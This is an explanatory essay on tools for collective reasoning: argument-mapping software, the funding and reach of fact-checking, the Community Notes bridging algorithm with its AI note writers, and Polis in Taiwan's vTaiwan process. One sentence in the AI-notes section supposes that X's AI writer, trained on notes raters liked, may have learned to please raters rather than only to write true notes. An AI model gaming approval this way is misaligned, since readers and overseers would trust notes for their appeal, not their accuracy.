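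Most of the 18 are easy, but the end of the letter is awkward. "Most people walk there anyway" answers the shopkeepers, but it could also support the point about danger, since more walkers means more people at risk. A paragraph can leave this open, but whoever makes the map has to choose where the sentence goes. The label has also changed. The letter mentions "most people", but only a claim about customers answers the shopkeepers, and people who walk down a street don't necessarily buy anything there. A resident who notices this has found a weak point in the argument, and finding weak points is the main promised benefit of mapping.

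### From planning problems to Kialo

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems for planning problems, where people often disagree even about what the problem is. These systems record questions, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. In the late 1980s, Jeff Conklin and Michael Begeman turned the idea into a computer program called gIBIS. Researchers hoped that software designers would use such programs during meetings to record the reasons for their choices, so that anyone maintaining the software years later could look them up.

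Many users of argument mapping software found that dividing ideas into labelled boxes interrupted their thinking, and that the finished maps were hard to change. One industrial trial of the mapping tool gIBIS went well enough for Conklin to launch a commercial version, QuestMap, in the early 1990s. A few organisations used it heavily, but it failed in the market. *Facilitated Hypertext for Collective Sensemaking* (Conklin, Selvin and colleagues, 2003) compares the effort of learning to map with that of becoming fluent in a new language.

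They designed their next tool, Compendium, for a trained facilitator, so the other participants have very little to learn. The facilitator builds the map on a projected screen while the group talks, checking each item with them. By 2005 Compendium had users in government, charities, education and business, and its developers were making it open source.

Rationale grew out of philosophy teaching. *Computer-supported argumentation* (Scheuer, Loll and colleagues, 2010) describes it as the commercial successor to Reason!Able, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder used to teach reasoning. Van Gelder (2007) intended Rationale for both students and professionals. He later built add-ins for Microsoft Word and PowerPoint, which let people make maps in programs they already used. His *Software* page dates the add-ins to 2015 and 2016. Rationale is still available, and Reasoning Lab's *More about Rationale*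 presents it mainly as a way to improve critical thinking.

Two later websites tried to bring mapping to the general public. Debategraph, which dates from 2008, lets people build large maps together and explore them by clicking on a statement to centre it. Kialo opened to the public in August 2017 with a simpler layout that lists points for a claim on one side and points against it on the other. Users can open any point to see the arguments about it and rate its impact on a five-point scale. In *Socratrees*, Jeuris (2018) wrote that Kialo was probably the most popular tool of its kind, but that all such tools had remained niche outside research.

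Jeuris suspected that earlier tools were too complicated, so he built one with only statements, support and opposition. Over six weeks, 18 people posted 128 statements on it. Most learned to use it with little guidance, and all 14 who answered a survey thought its structure could improve online discussion. But Jeuris had invited them and replied to their statements himself, so they had an attentive audience that a new user of a public site can't count on.

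### Kialo's move into classrooms

Kialo now has a separate version for teachers, Kialo Edu. Its launch announcement presented mapping as a way to teach critical thinking, because students must give reasons for and against a claim while responding to their classmates. All Kialo Edu discussions are private, and the company advises teachers not to use the public site with students.

Kialo aims much of its recent publicity at schools. Kialo Edu's *What Kialo has been up to in 2025 (so far)* (2025) describes conferences for educators and a webinar on classroom discussion. The Austrian education ministry has given Kialo Edu, the classroom version, its seal of approval for learning apps. Kialo Edu is free for classes and has no advertising, so wide use in schools wouldn't show that schools are willing to pay for it.

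Kialo's public site is still open, and reliable figures for its users and income are scarce, as they are for Rationale and Debategraph. Its move to classrooms is therefore clearer from where the company directs its efforts than from user numbers. There is also little sign that the company has proved its classroom version works. It cites a 2025 report placing Kialo at Level IV, the lowest of the four levels of evidence in American education law. A product can reach that level with a plausible research-based rationale, before anyone has shown that students learn more.

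### The cost of stating structure too early

Frank Shipman and Catherine Marshall offered a general explanation for failures like QuestMap's in *Formality Considered Harmful* (1999). They had worked on systems that asked users to label, link or categorise information, and had noticed that people often avoided doing so. They gave four reasons, all of which apply to the resident's letter:

- Stating structure takes attention away from the task. The resident wants to persuade the council, and the 18 decisions are a distraction from that.
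- People know things they can't easily put into words. The resident may feel unsafe on the street without being able to say which premise makes it dangerous.
- Early structure commits people before they know what they think. Halfway through, the resident may realise that the real problem is speeding. "Close the street" is then the wrong main claim, and everything beneath it may have to move.
- The right structure depends on the person and the purpose. A shopkeeper might organise the same dispute around trade, and a traffic engineer around accidents at different times of day.

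Shipman and Marshall favoured letting people write informally at first, then add structure gradually as they saw a use for it. On this view, the resident should write the letter first and map it only if the dispute becomes hard to follow.

This fits the complaints about early mapping software, but making mapping easier could also make it less useful. Buckingham Shum and colleagues argue that the effort is to be expected, because working out distinctions and relationships is how people come to understand a subject better. If so, a resident who lets someone else draw the map may never notice the gap between "people" and "customers". A councillor reading the map could still notice it, so readers lose much less than contributors do when someone else draws the map.

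### Who does the work and who benefits

The meeting scheduler Grudin described failed because subordinates had to keep calendars for their manager's benefit. He blamed the failure of much other group software on the same mismatch between who does the work and who benefits. He thought developers learned little from these failures, because a laboratory test can't reproduce the politics and incentives of a real workplace.

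Unwilling contributors may also fight back. Grudin describes a project management system in which an employee reported a problem with a priority task. The system began requesting progress reports for the chief executive, so employees stopped reporting such problems. When the system flagged their silence, they wrote programs that opened files and changed the dates to make it look as if they were working. The company eventually withdrew the system.

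In the street dispute, the resident makes the 18 decisions and the councillor gets a document that is easier to read. The map may even weaken the resident's case, because the shops' objection has a box as prominent as the resident's own reasons. Grudin expected similar trouble with software for group decisions, which might record things people would rather keep in the meeting, or interfere with private lobbying. A shopkeeper who can phone a councillor has little reason to post an objection where the whole neighbourhood can attack it.

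The two theories make different predictions about someone who maps a private decision, such as whether to change jobs. This person does all the work and gets all the benefit, so Grudin's theory doesn't predict that they would stop. Shipman and Marshall would still expect them to find the structure a burden. Most people make such decisions without drawing a map, which suggests that Grudin's mismatch isn't the whole explanation, though they may never have heard of mapping.

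Compendium's facilitator reduces both problems. Participants can talk normally, and they benefit during the meeting because they can see their views recorded. Buckingham Shum and colleagues, who cite Grudin, wanted this immediate benefit because they didn't expect designers to record their reasons just to help an unknown colleague years later. But somebody has to pay the facilitator, so the method suits an important meeting better than an argument between neighbours.

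Grudin also pointed out that organisations can make unwelcome work part of the job. Programmers once resisted writing notes to explain their code, but by 1988 many had learned to do so in training and accepted it as normal. Schools can similarly assign argument maps as homework.

### What students gain

The best-known evidence that mapping helps students comes from a 2004 study by van Gelder and colleagues. Students taught with argument mapping improved by 20% on the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, according to *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument mapping and similar methods in higher education.

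A percentage gain is hard to compare with the gains from other teaching because it doesn't account for how much students' scores vary. Researchers usually divide the gain in points by the standard deviation, a measure of that variation, to get an effect size. Suppose a class's average rises 20%, from 20 points to 24. The effect size is 0.8 if the standard deviation is 5 points, but only 0.33 if it is 12.

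Other ways of teaching critical thinking help too. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (Van Gelder, 2015) cites a review by Philip Abrami and colleagues of 117 studies of teaching it at the college level. The average effect size was about 0.34, though it varied widely with the method. Argument mapping would therefore be much better than the typical method if its effect were 0.8, but only about average if it were 0.33.

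*Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning* (Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, 2019) reports benefits for intelligence analysts as well as university students, so working adults can apparently gain from training. However, van Gelder developed some of the software and has a stake in the results.

The 2025 review gives reasons for caution. Of its 45 studies, 34 were quasi-experiments, which typically compare groups without random assignment, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Because some researchers used standardised tests and others used course marks, the reviewers did not try to combine the results into one effect size. They concluded that mapping is probably effective in limited, controlled teaching settings. Its success often depends on skilled feedback from a teacher, so it is hard to credit the software alone.

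Part of the benefit may also come from outlining, which requires only a word processor. In experiments that the reviewers describe, students who made either argument maps or hierarchical outlines remembered more than students who wrote summaries.

### Why students don't become adult users

The studies mostly measured what individual students had learned rather than whether a map helps a group settle a dispute. Most of the 45 studies used mapping to help students read, plan essays or learn to argue, and only two used it mainly to build shared or personal knowledge of a subject. A student who learns to notice unanswered objections may go on noticing them in ordinary prose, so a successful course could improve students' thinking without creating new customers for the software.

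Schools also fill all four roles that a collective reasoning tool needs: contributor, reader, decision-maker and funder. Students contribute because a teacher tells them to, and the teacher reads the map and decides on a mark. The school pays for the teacher's time even when the software is free. Outside school, a contributor may do the same work without anyone reading the result.

One person who tried Kialo thought it failed to catch on partly because it takes away writers' control over emphasis. An essayist can return to a strong point and pass quickly over a weak one, but on Kialo people get little credit for restating a point someone has already made. The same person thought a good map would go unappreciated because the site had so few readers. Essays and academic papers already served people who wanted a careful argument, and the beginners most likely to benefit from a map cared least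 about the details. Some claims had an overwhelming number of objections and others lacked important ones, which made the maps unreliable for learning about a subject.

These complaints are only one person's view, but they fit Grudin's theory quite well. The people with the best arguments already have ways to publish them, and mapping them would be extra work that mainly benefits beginners.

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* why he always turns down grant applications for argument-mapping projects. He thinks hardly anyone goes online looking for an argument. People attack their opponents, or publish an opinion and reluctantly defend it when someone objects. They would put more effort into this only if it helped them persuade others, and he considers mapping an inefficient way to persuade. He adds that an app for arguing needs enough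 users that anyone who wants an argument can quickly find a willing opponent, and that even dating apps, which offer people more, struggle with this problem.

Alexander also thinks maps misrepresent most disagreements. "Lockdowns hurt the economy" does not by itself show that a lockdown is a bad idea. People would have to estimate the harm, compare it with the benefits, and decide how much weight to give civil rights. He doubts that adding more boxes solves this, since disagreements often come from weighing the same evidence differently. The resident's map, for example, doesn't show how many lost customers would outweigh cleaner air.

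He may be too quick to conclude that maps help only people with poor working memories. One of his readers finds shared notes helpful during a disagreement, because people can set a point aside without losing it. Seeing how large the disagreement is also makes it easier for them to concede one point without feeling that they have lost the whole argument. But two people can do this in an ordinary shared document.

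### Joyce's defence of maps for readers

Jamie Joyce runs the Society Library, a non-profit that maps public debates. She replied to Alexander in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, which she had an AI model rewrite in his style. She agrees that an app won't fix arguments on social media. She thinks the proper users of a map are people outside the argument, such as a council member who has to vote the next day and has no time to read the research.

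Her main example is a map of the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Her team collected 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references. This took about 8,000 hours, or roughly 80 minutes per item, and the map was still unfinished when the grant ran out. Even at $25 an hour, the labour would have cost $200,000. By the count used for the resident's letter, a map of that size takes over 23,000 decisions. However, her organisation now has AI tools that build maps ten times as large.

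Joyce answers Alexander's lockdown example by saying that the endless further questions belong in the map, each with its own evidence and objections. Her software has more than 20 kinds of link between items, including one for evidence that makes a claim less probable. This is a good reply to the charge that maps can't represent complicated arguments. But readers still have to weigh the evidence at the end, and a map that represents everything is too big for most people to read.

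She also says that philosophers and lawyers have mapped arguments for two thousand years. Thomas Aquinas, for instance, arranged his *Summa Theologica* as objections and replies. But he wrote in prose, so the example also supports the view that prose can already do the job. Her comparison with Wikipedia supports that view too, because the volunteers who organise disputed claims there for a huge audience mostly write ordinary articles.

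Joyce says the people who have approached the Society Library include a mediator helping cities with ballot decisions, a senator, and OpenAI's policy team. These are more promising users than people arguing on social media because they have decisions to make or advice to give. However, she gives no example of a map changing a decision, and several of her examples are requests for work or advice, which don't show that anyone used the result.

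Her solution to Grudin's problem is to pay researchers to do the mapping and give readers the results in whatever format they like, such as a report, draft legislation or a chatbot. The map is kept as a record that anyone can check. She says the Society Library was never trying to sell the maps themselves. She would like schools and public bodies to teach this kind of inquiry as standard, but expects people to do it only if they are made to, and adds that "students can be forced".

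## Fact-checking and Community Notes

Reading a fact-check takes a few minutes and no training, so it is much easier than using an argument map. Fact-checks also tend to make people's beliefs more accurate. But few people who read a false story go on to read the article that debunks it, and readers pay for little of the fact-checking.

### What a correction does to beliefs

There is fairly encouraging evidence that corrections change the minds of people who see them, but this doesn't show that people look for corrections. In *Birdwatch*, Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of Community Notes on Twitter (now X), where they worked at the time. In April 2022 they surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some a misleading tweet alone and others the tweet with a correction beneath it. Those who saw a correction were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim.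 The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and comparable to what large studies have found for journalists' fact-checks.

The result depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they asked whether the tweet was "accurate", the corrections made no significant difference. They suspect many people accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still felt the tweet expressed a larger truth.

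### Who reads fact-checks

Survey respondents see a correction because researchers show it to them. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler studied what people read on their own by combining a survey of 2,525 Americans with records of the web pages the respondents visited between 7 October and 14 November 2016. They counted visits to four fact-checkers (PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, Snopes and the Washington Post's Fact Checker) and to a long list of websites that published dubious stories.

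| | Read a fact-check | Read no fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Visited an untrustworthy site | 18.6% | 25.7% |
| Visited no untrustworthy site | 6.7% | 49.0% |

About a quarter of Americans read at least one fact-check in those five weeks, a respectable audience for specialised journalism. About 42% of visitors to untrustworthy sites read one, compared with 12% of everyone else, perhaps because people who read a lot of political news are more likely to come across both.

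People rarely saw the fact-check they needed. The researchers identified 111 people who had read a false article that a fact-checker had specifically debunked, and only three of them read the debunking. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. People seldom looked for other information either. Only 2% of visits to untrustworthy sites were followed by a visit to Google within 30 seconds, half the rate for ordinary news sites.

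These records don't show why people didn't look. Someone who believes a story has no obvious reason to check it and may not know that a fact-check exists. Some people may also prefer not to have their own side's stories checked.

### Checking your own side's news

In *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?* (2021), Chopra, Haaland and Roth tested that last possibility on people who had voted for Joe Biden. In January and February 2021, the researchers offered these voters a free weekly newsletter containing the three top stories about Biden's economic relief plan. For most people, the stories came from MSNBC, a liberal broadcaster, and for some they came from Fox News, a conservative one. The researchers told a random selection of each group that they would fact-check every story and flag any inaccuracies.

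Fact-checking did not affect which stories appeared, and readers could ignore the flags, so it gave someone who cared only about accuracy no reason to want the newsletter less.

| Newsletter and readers | Signed up without fact-checking | Change with fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC, all readers | 49.7% | +1.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| MSNBC, very liberal readers | 59.7% | −6.2 points |
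| MSNBC, other readers | 45.0% | +4.5 points |
| Fox News, all readers | 34.3% | +10.0 points |

Overall demand for checking MSNBC was weak, even though 59% of readers expected at least one of the three stories to contain an error and 95% had at least some trust in the researchers' ability to check them. Very liberal readers, like the others, thought the fact-checked newsletter would be more accurate. They still wanted it less, which is hard to explain unless some of them were reading to have their views confirmed.

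The Fox News result is weaker evidence of that motive. These Biden voters expected 72% of Fox stories to contain errors, compared with 30% of MSNBC stories, so they could have thought that Fox needed checking more. (When the researchers checked, they found errors in about a tenth of the stories from each.)

These results warrant some caution because the researchers did not plan the split between very liberal and other readers when they registered the experiment, and their main results leave out the 44% of people who failed an attention check. They also studied only Biden voters and one political topic. But *Do People Value More Informative News?* (Chopra, Haaland and Roth, 2020), an earlier set of experiments on more than 15,000 Americans, similarly found that people wanted a newspaper less after learning that it was less likely to suppress information.

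These results make fact-checking a poor investment for a publisher like MSNBC. The publisher would attract some moderate readers but lose some of its most enthusiastic ones, so its audience would barely grow.

### Who paid for fact-checking

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, became one of the largest funders of fact-checking. Its programme could limit a false claim's spread even if nobody opened the fact-check. Fact-checkers rated posts, and according to PolitiFact, one of the participants, Meta then showed false or misleading posts to fewer people and notified those who had shared them.

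In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would drop its fact-checkers and adopt notes written by users, as X had done. He said fact-checkers were "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created (UTS, 2025). The programme has formally ended only in the United States, but fact-checkers elsewhere now have to plan for losing it.

For its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 45.5% of their revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025, when grants supplied 46.2%. No other source averaged more than 14%. These shares are rough, since the averages for all sources add up to about 128%, but they suggest that readers supply little of the revenue. Only 3.6% of the organisations put any fact-checks behind a paywall.

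Larger audiences did not fix the fact-checking organisations' finances. In 2025, 62% of them gained readers or viewers, yet 45% lost revenue and 38% cut full-time staff. About 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis.

The field has shrunk only a little so far. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024 but still more than twice the number ten years earlier. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing. One of those that stopped, Logically Facts in Ireland, had lost its income from Meta and TikTok. The Washington Post also dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when its author took a buyout.

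### Google's fact-check labels

Fact-checkers added a short piece of code called ClaimReview to their articles so that search engines could recognise them. Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* describes how Google's results then showed the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion, so people could learn the verdict without opening the article.

In June 2025, Google (2025) announced that it would stop displaying ClaimReview information, along with six other search features, including vehicle listings and estimated salaries. It said the seven features were not commonly used and no longer gave people significant extra value.

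Fact-checkers disagreed. Poynter (2025), which runs the International Fact-Checking Network, notes that fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles, and that Google estimated in 2019 that people saw the results about 4 billion times a year. According to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*, Google told the European Union that people there had seen the results 120 million times in the first half of 2024. A Google spokesperson replied that the change affected a very small percentage of results and that tests showed no effect on traffic to the fact-checkers' pages.

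Both sides could be right about the numbers, because even billions of appearances are a small share of Google's results. But traffic is a poor measure of a label's effect, because people could read the label without clicking. Comparing what people believed after searching with and without the labels would have been a better test.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes puts corrections under posts on X, where people see them without asking for them. It began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. In its first 45 weeks, 2,558 volunteers wrote 15,368 notes, and 7,544 people rated them.

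To apply bridging, the system has to estimate how much of a note's support comes only from people who share its point of view. Wojcik and colleagues give the formula, in which 1 means that a rater finds a note helpful and 0 means that they don't:

predicted rating = general term + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software estimates the viewpoints and the other numbers by finding the values that best fit everyone's past ratings, without any labels for who is liberal or conservative. In the 2022 version, X showed a note to the public if its helpfulness term was at least 0.40.

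Suppose there are 90 raters in camp A, each with a viewpoint of +1, and 10 in camp B, each with a viewpoint of −1. The general term is 0.2 and everyone's leniency is zero. Two notes receive these ratings:

| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | All raters | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Note 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

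For note 1, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for camp A and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for camp B, which matches the ratings. For note 2, it gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for both camps. Note 2 appears and note 1 doesn't, even though note 1 has more support overall. Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84% of ratings to be favourable, would have shown note 1 but not note 2.

Now suppose that only camp A rates note 1. Its helpfulness and viewpoint must add up to 0.8, but the ratings can't show how much belongs to each. The software settles this with a penalty on large values, which is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint. The smallest total penalty comes from a helpfulness of about 0.13 and a viewpoint of about 0.67, so the note stays hidden. Praise from one side is never enough by itself, however many people give it. (The table ignores this penalty, which would lower both helpfulness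 scores a little but wouldn't change which note appears.)

The method measures agreement rather than truth, so note 1 still gets 0.3 if it is correct but camp B simply dislikes it. Mündges (2026) complains in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that this effectively lets partisans veto accurate notes on viral posts.

Organised groups may be able to exploit that veto. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy, which a note refuted after about three hours. The person who posted the story asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and the note lost its helpful status about a day later. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. The Tow Center, which investigated the case, found at least 20 similar appeals.

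The notes that do appear seem reliable, at least on Covid-19 and vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most closely. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on that subject to be entirely accurate.

### Few notes appear, and many arrive late

About 10% of the notes that people write on X ever appear, according to Mündges. Some stay hidden because raters disagree, but many do because too few people rate them. A note needs roughly ten ratings to have a realistic chance of appearing, and Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

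Successful notes also take hours to appear. In a field test on X, Li and Bakker (2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*) found that the median successful note by a human took 5.9 hours to reach helpful status. A viral post usually gets most of its views in the first few hours.

Once a note appears on a post, it substantially reduces engagement. In an experiment Wojcik and colleagues ran on Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. Miller and colleagues cite one later study that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note appeared, and another that found notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 62%.

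The delay limits these effects. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and 6,000 of them happen before the note appears. A 46% reduction in the other 4,000 prevents 1,840 reposts, or about 18% of the total. If the note had appeared after 1,000 reposts, it would have prevented 4,140.

### Notes written by AI

X has tried to increase the supply and speed of notes by letting AI systems write them. Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to connect their own AI writers. The system sends these writers posts that users have flagged, either by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. People still rate every note, and their ratings decide whether it appears.

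X limits how many notes an AI writer can write each day based on how raters judged its earlier notes. The writer's score is the number of notes approved minus the number rejected, divided by the total, which excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and a score of 20% allows 500. Of the 65 AI accounts that had started the qualifying process, 32 published a note for rating and 19 were still active in June 2026.

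In June 2026, X's own AI writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, while using only 22% of the ratings. It used so few partly because a second program predicts which notes will fail and deletes them, sometimes after only three ratings. When the AI writer and someone else both proposed a note on the same post, the AI writer's note came first 60% of the time.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes appearing each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but judging by their figures, AI notes also seem to have replaced some human ones. If X's AI writer still had a 52% share in September 2026, all other writers together were producing about 89% (0.48 × 1.86) of the total from a year earlier. Some of those notes came from other AI writers, so the number of successful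 human notes had probably fallen by more than a tenth. People may have stopped writing notes because an AI had already written a good one, in which case readers lost little. But activity on X could also have changed for other reasons.

AI's effect on quality is less clear. Of the notes written by the AI writer that Li and Bakker tested, 13.1% appeared, compared with 18.0% of human notes, but raters rejected only 1.1% of the AI notes, compared with 4.1% of the human ones. The AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which put them at a disadvantage. These figures measure approval rather than accuracy. X trained its own AI writer on notes that people had found helpful, so it may have learned to please raters as well as to write true notes. Independent fact-checkers could compare accuracy by checking a random sample of human and AI notes without knowing which were which.

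In February 2026, X also introduced Collaborative Notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) explains that Grok writes a first draft and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. Volunteers can therefore improve a note without writing one from scratch.

### Meta's version

By September 2026, about a year and a half after launching in the United States, Meta's version of Community Notes had more than 1.4 million contributors. But they had produced only about 50,000 published notes, or one for every 28 contributors. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July alone, a far larger audience than fact-checkers could expect if people had to seek out their articles.

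Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49 million pieces of content in the European Union that carried fact-check labels in 2025. The gap probably exists mainly because Meta's software automatically applied a fact-checker's verdict to copies of the same claim, while users have to write and approve a new note for each post. The comparison therefore exaggerates the difference in how much work fact-checkers and users did, but it is still relevant to readers, who may see any of the copies.

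Meta says it now adds notes to twice as many American posts a day as it labelled under the fact-checking programme. This is hard to reconcile with the European figures unless the two counts measure different things, and Mündges knows of no published American data that would resolve the discrepancy.

The notes also cover different claims from fact-checks. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% of the Instagram posts had a note, compared with 20.5% of the X posts. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

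Even when a note appears, it does less than the old labels did. A note doesn't cause Meta to reduce a post's reach, and readers may have to click "more" to see the note's full text.

Meta is now testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, where it still pays professional fact-checkers. Its Oversight Board has urged it to keep both, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). When Meta announced the test, it did not name any result that would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

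## Online deliberation with Polis in Taiwan

Polis uses bridging, as Community Notes does, but for public policy instead of corrections. Its most famous user is vTaiwan, a project in which Taiwanese volunteers and officials combined online voting with public meetings to work out new laws. vTaiwan helped break several deadlocks in its first few years, but has since shrunk to a handful of volunteers.

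### From votes to groups

A Polis conversation starts with an organiser's question and a few opening statements. Participants vote on the statements and can add their own. Polis has no reply button, and Audrey Tang, an activist programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister, thought this gave trolls much less reason to take part.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how their software turns the votes into groups:

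1. It records "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Most people don't vote on every statement, so it fills each gap with the average of the votes that others cast. If three people agreed and one disagreed, the average is 0.5.
2. It leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It places everyone else on a flat map, with people who voted alike close together.
4. It tries dividing the map into two, three, four and five groups, and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

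Polis doesn't analyze the text of the statements, so it worked in Chinese without any changes. But it also can't detect when two statements mean the same thing, and people submit more duplicates as a conversation grows.

Polis then scores how well each statement does across the groups. For each group, it calculates

(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who voted)

and multiplies the results together. Suppose there are 80 people in one group and 20 in the other, and everyone votes on two statements:

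| | Large group | Small group | Overall agreement | Cross-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 72 of 80 agree | 4 of 20 agree | 76% | 73/82 × 5/22 = 0.20 |
| Statement 2 | 60 of 80 agree | 15 of 20 agree | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

Statement 1 has slightly more support overall, but statement 2 scores much higher because most people in both groups agree with it. The added 1 and 2 also limit how much a very small group can lower a statement's score. A group of two who both disagree multiplies the score by 1/4, while a group of 20 who all disagree multiplies it by 1/22.

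Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because each extra group tends to lower them. A statement supported by three-quarters of every group scores about 0.56 with two large groups, but only about 0.24 with five.

Participants can't vote on everything, so the order of the statements matters too. Polis is more likely to show statements that are new, attract agreement or help to place people on the map. Other things being equal, it is about 20 times as likely to show a statement with no votes as one with 15. Even so, Gelauff found that participants had access to fewer than half the statements in a conversation. He also found that nobody can reproduce the reported groups from the exported votes, partly because the software starts each calculation from the previous result. He advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes.

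### The Uber consultation

In spring 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade agreement with China. A community of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") helped them broadcast and organise. That December, according to Participedia, the cabinet minister Jaclyn Tsai asked for volunteers at a g0v event to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy, and they built vTaiwan.

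One early case concerned a new type of company, intended to let start-ups register in Taiwan rather than the Cayman Islands. According to Tang's slides on Speaker Deck, a draft act was in the legislature three months after the first discussion.

The best-known case came in 2015, when taxi drivers were fighting Uber's arrival. The original Polis prompt, preserved in *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX, carrying passengers in private cars"), asked people to begin their statements with "I feel". The organisers said they wanted to find shared opinions rather than count how many people took each side, and that they would ask the transport ministry to respond afterwards.

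Nearly 2,000 people took part, and about 100 of them wrote almost 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The software also dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants and 98 statements. The volunteers reported more than 4,000 participants, perhaps because they counted other parts of the consultation.

Voters split into supporters and opponents of Uber, with about twice as many opponents. But MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) describes seven statements that won almost universal approval. These included registering private passenger vehicles and letting drivers work for more than one fleet or platform. Wording strongly affected whether people agreed. Uber's opponents tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but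 they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

Some of the agreement was less useful than it sounded. One of the seven statements was that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime, which a taxi driver and an Uber driver could both support while wanting opposite rules. Ranking statements by agreement moves ones like this toward the top. Polis also didn't record how much people cared, so a taxi driver's vote counted the same as that of someone who took a taxi once a year.

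*Sorting a Public?*, a critical study of the Uber case, argues that dividing people into two camps may also have hidden more nuanced positions. But Small and colleagues think a conventional survey would have missed much of the nuance because its designers would have chosen all the statements in advance. Both could be right, since participants' statements can be more varied than the groups the software puts people into.

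In August 2015, the organisers took the results to a public meeting with Uber and its critics. A transport ministry official said he had come to listen as well as to give the government's position, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015). Uber accepted the points of agreement, and the government promised to put them into a new regulation. MIT Technology Review reports that the government adopted rules along those lines.

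The dispute continued for years. An opinion piece in the Taipei Times (2019) complained that legislators had imposed the world's harshest penalty for carrying passengers illegally, and that an "Uber clause" showed the combined power of the government and the taxi industry. The consultation helped shape one set of rules, but it didn't stop the taxi industry from pressing for others.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

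Many accounts of vTaiwan repeat that it handled 26 issues and that 80% of them led to government action. Both figures appear in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, a draft in which the project's own volunteers wrote that 26 cases had gone through the process by the end of February 2018 and that 80% had led to "some decisive government action". The draft gives examples, but it doesn't list all the cases or define decisive action.

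The claim became stronger as other people repeated it. MIT Technology Review attributed it to vTaiwan's website but dropped the word "some". In testimony to the US Congress, Noveck (2021) said that "over 80 percent" of the deliberations had led to decisive action, and credited the way the process builds consensus. The testimony cites *vTaiwan* (Hsiao, Lin and colleagues, 2018), a study that Tang co-wrote. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter of the book *Plurality*, which Tang also co-wrote, says that 80% of 28 issues led to "legislative action". Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, credit vTaiwan with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation, apparently mistaking the number of issues discussed for the number of laws.

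Taiwan's finance ministry had tried for about four years to legalise online alcohol sales, but alcohol merchants, online shops and groups worried about children's access couldn't agree on the rules. From March 2016, about 450 people discussed the problem on vTaiwan. Within weeks they had recommended limiting sales to a few companies, requiring credit cards and making customers collect their orders from convenience stores. The government put these recommendations into a draft bill and sent it to parliament in late April.

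A new government then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and this one never became law. The case could still count as decisive government action, or even as legislative action, because a bill reached parliament.

vTaiwan did contribute to at least one important law, which lets financial technology firms run small experiments outside the normal rules. The company-law and Uber cases also led to official proposals or rules. But the 80% figure is the project's own estimate and shouldn't be read as a share of issues that became law. An independent researcher could replace it by listing all the cases, what participants recommended in each, and what the law said a few years later.

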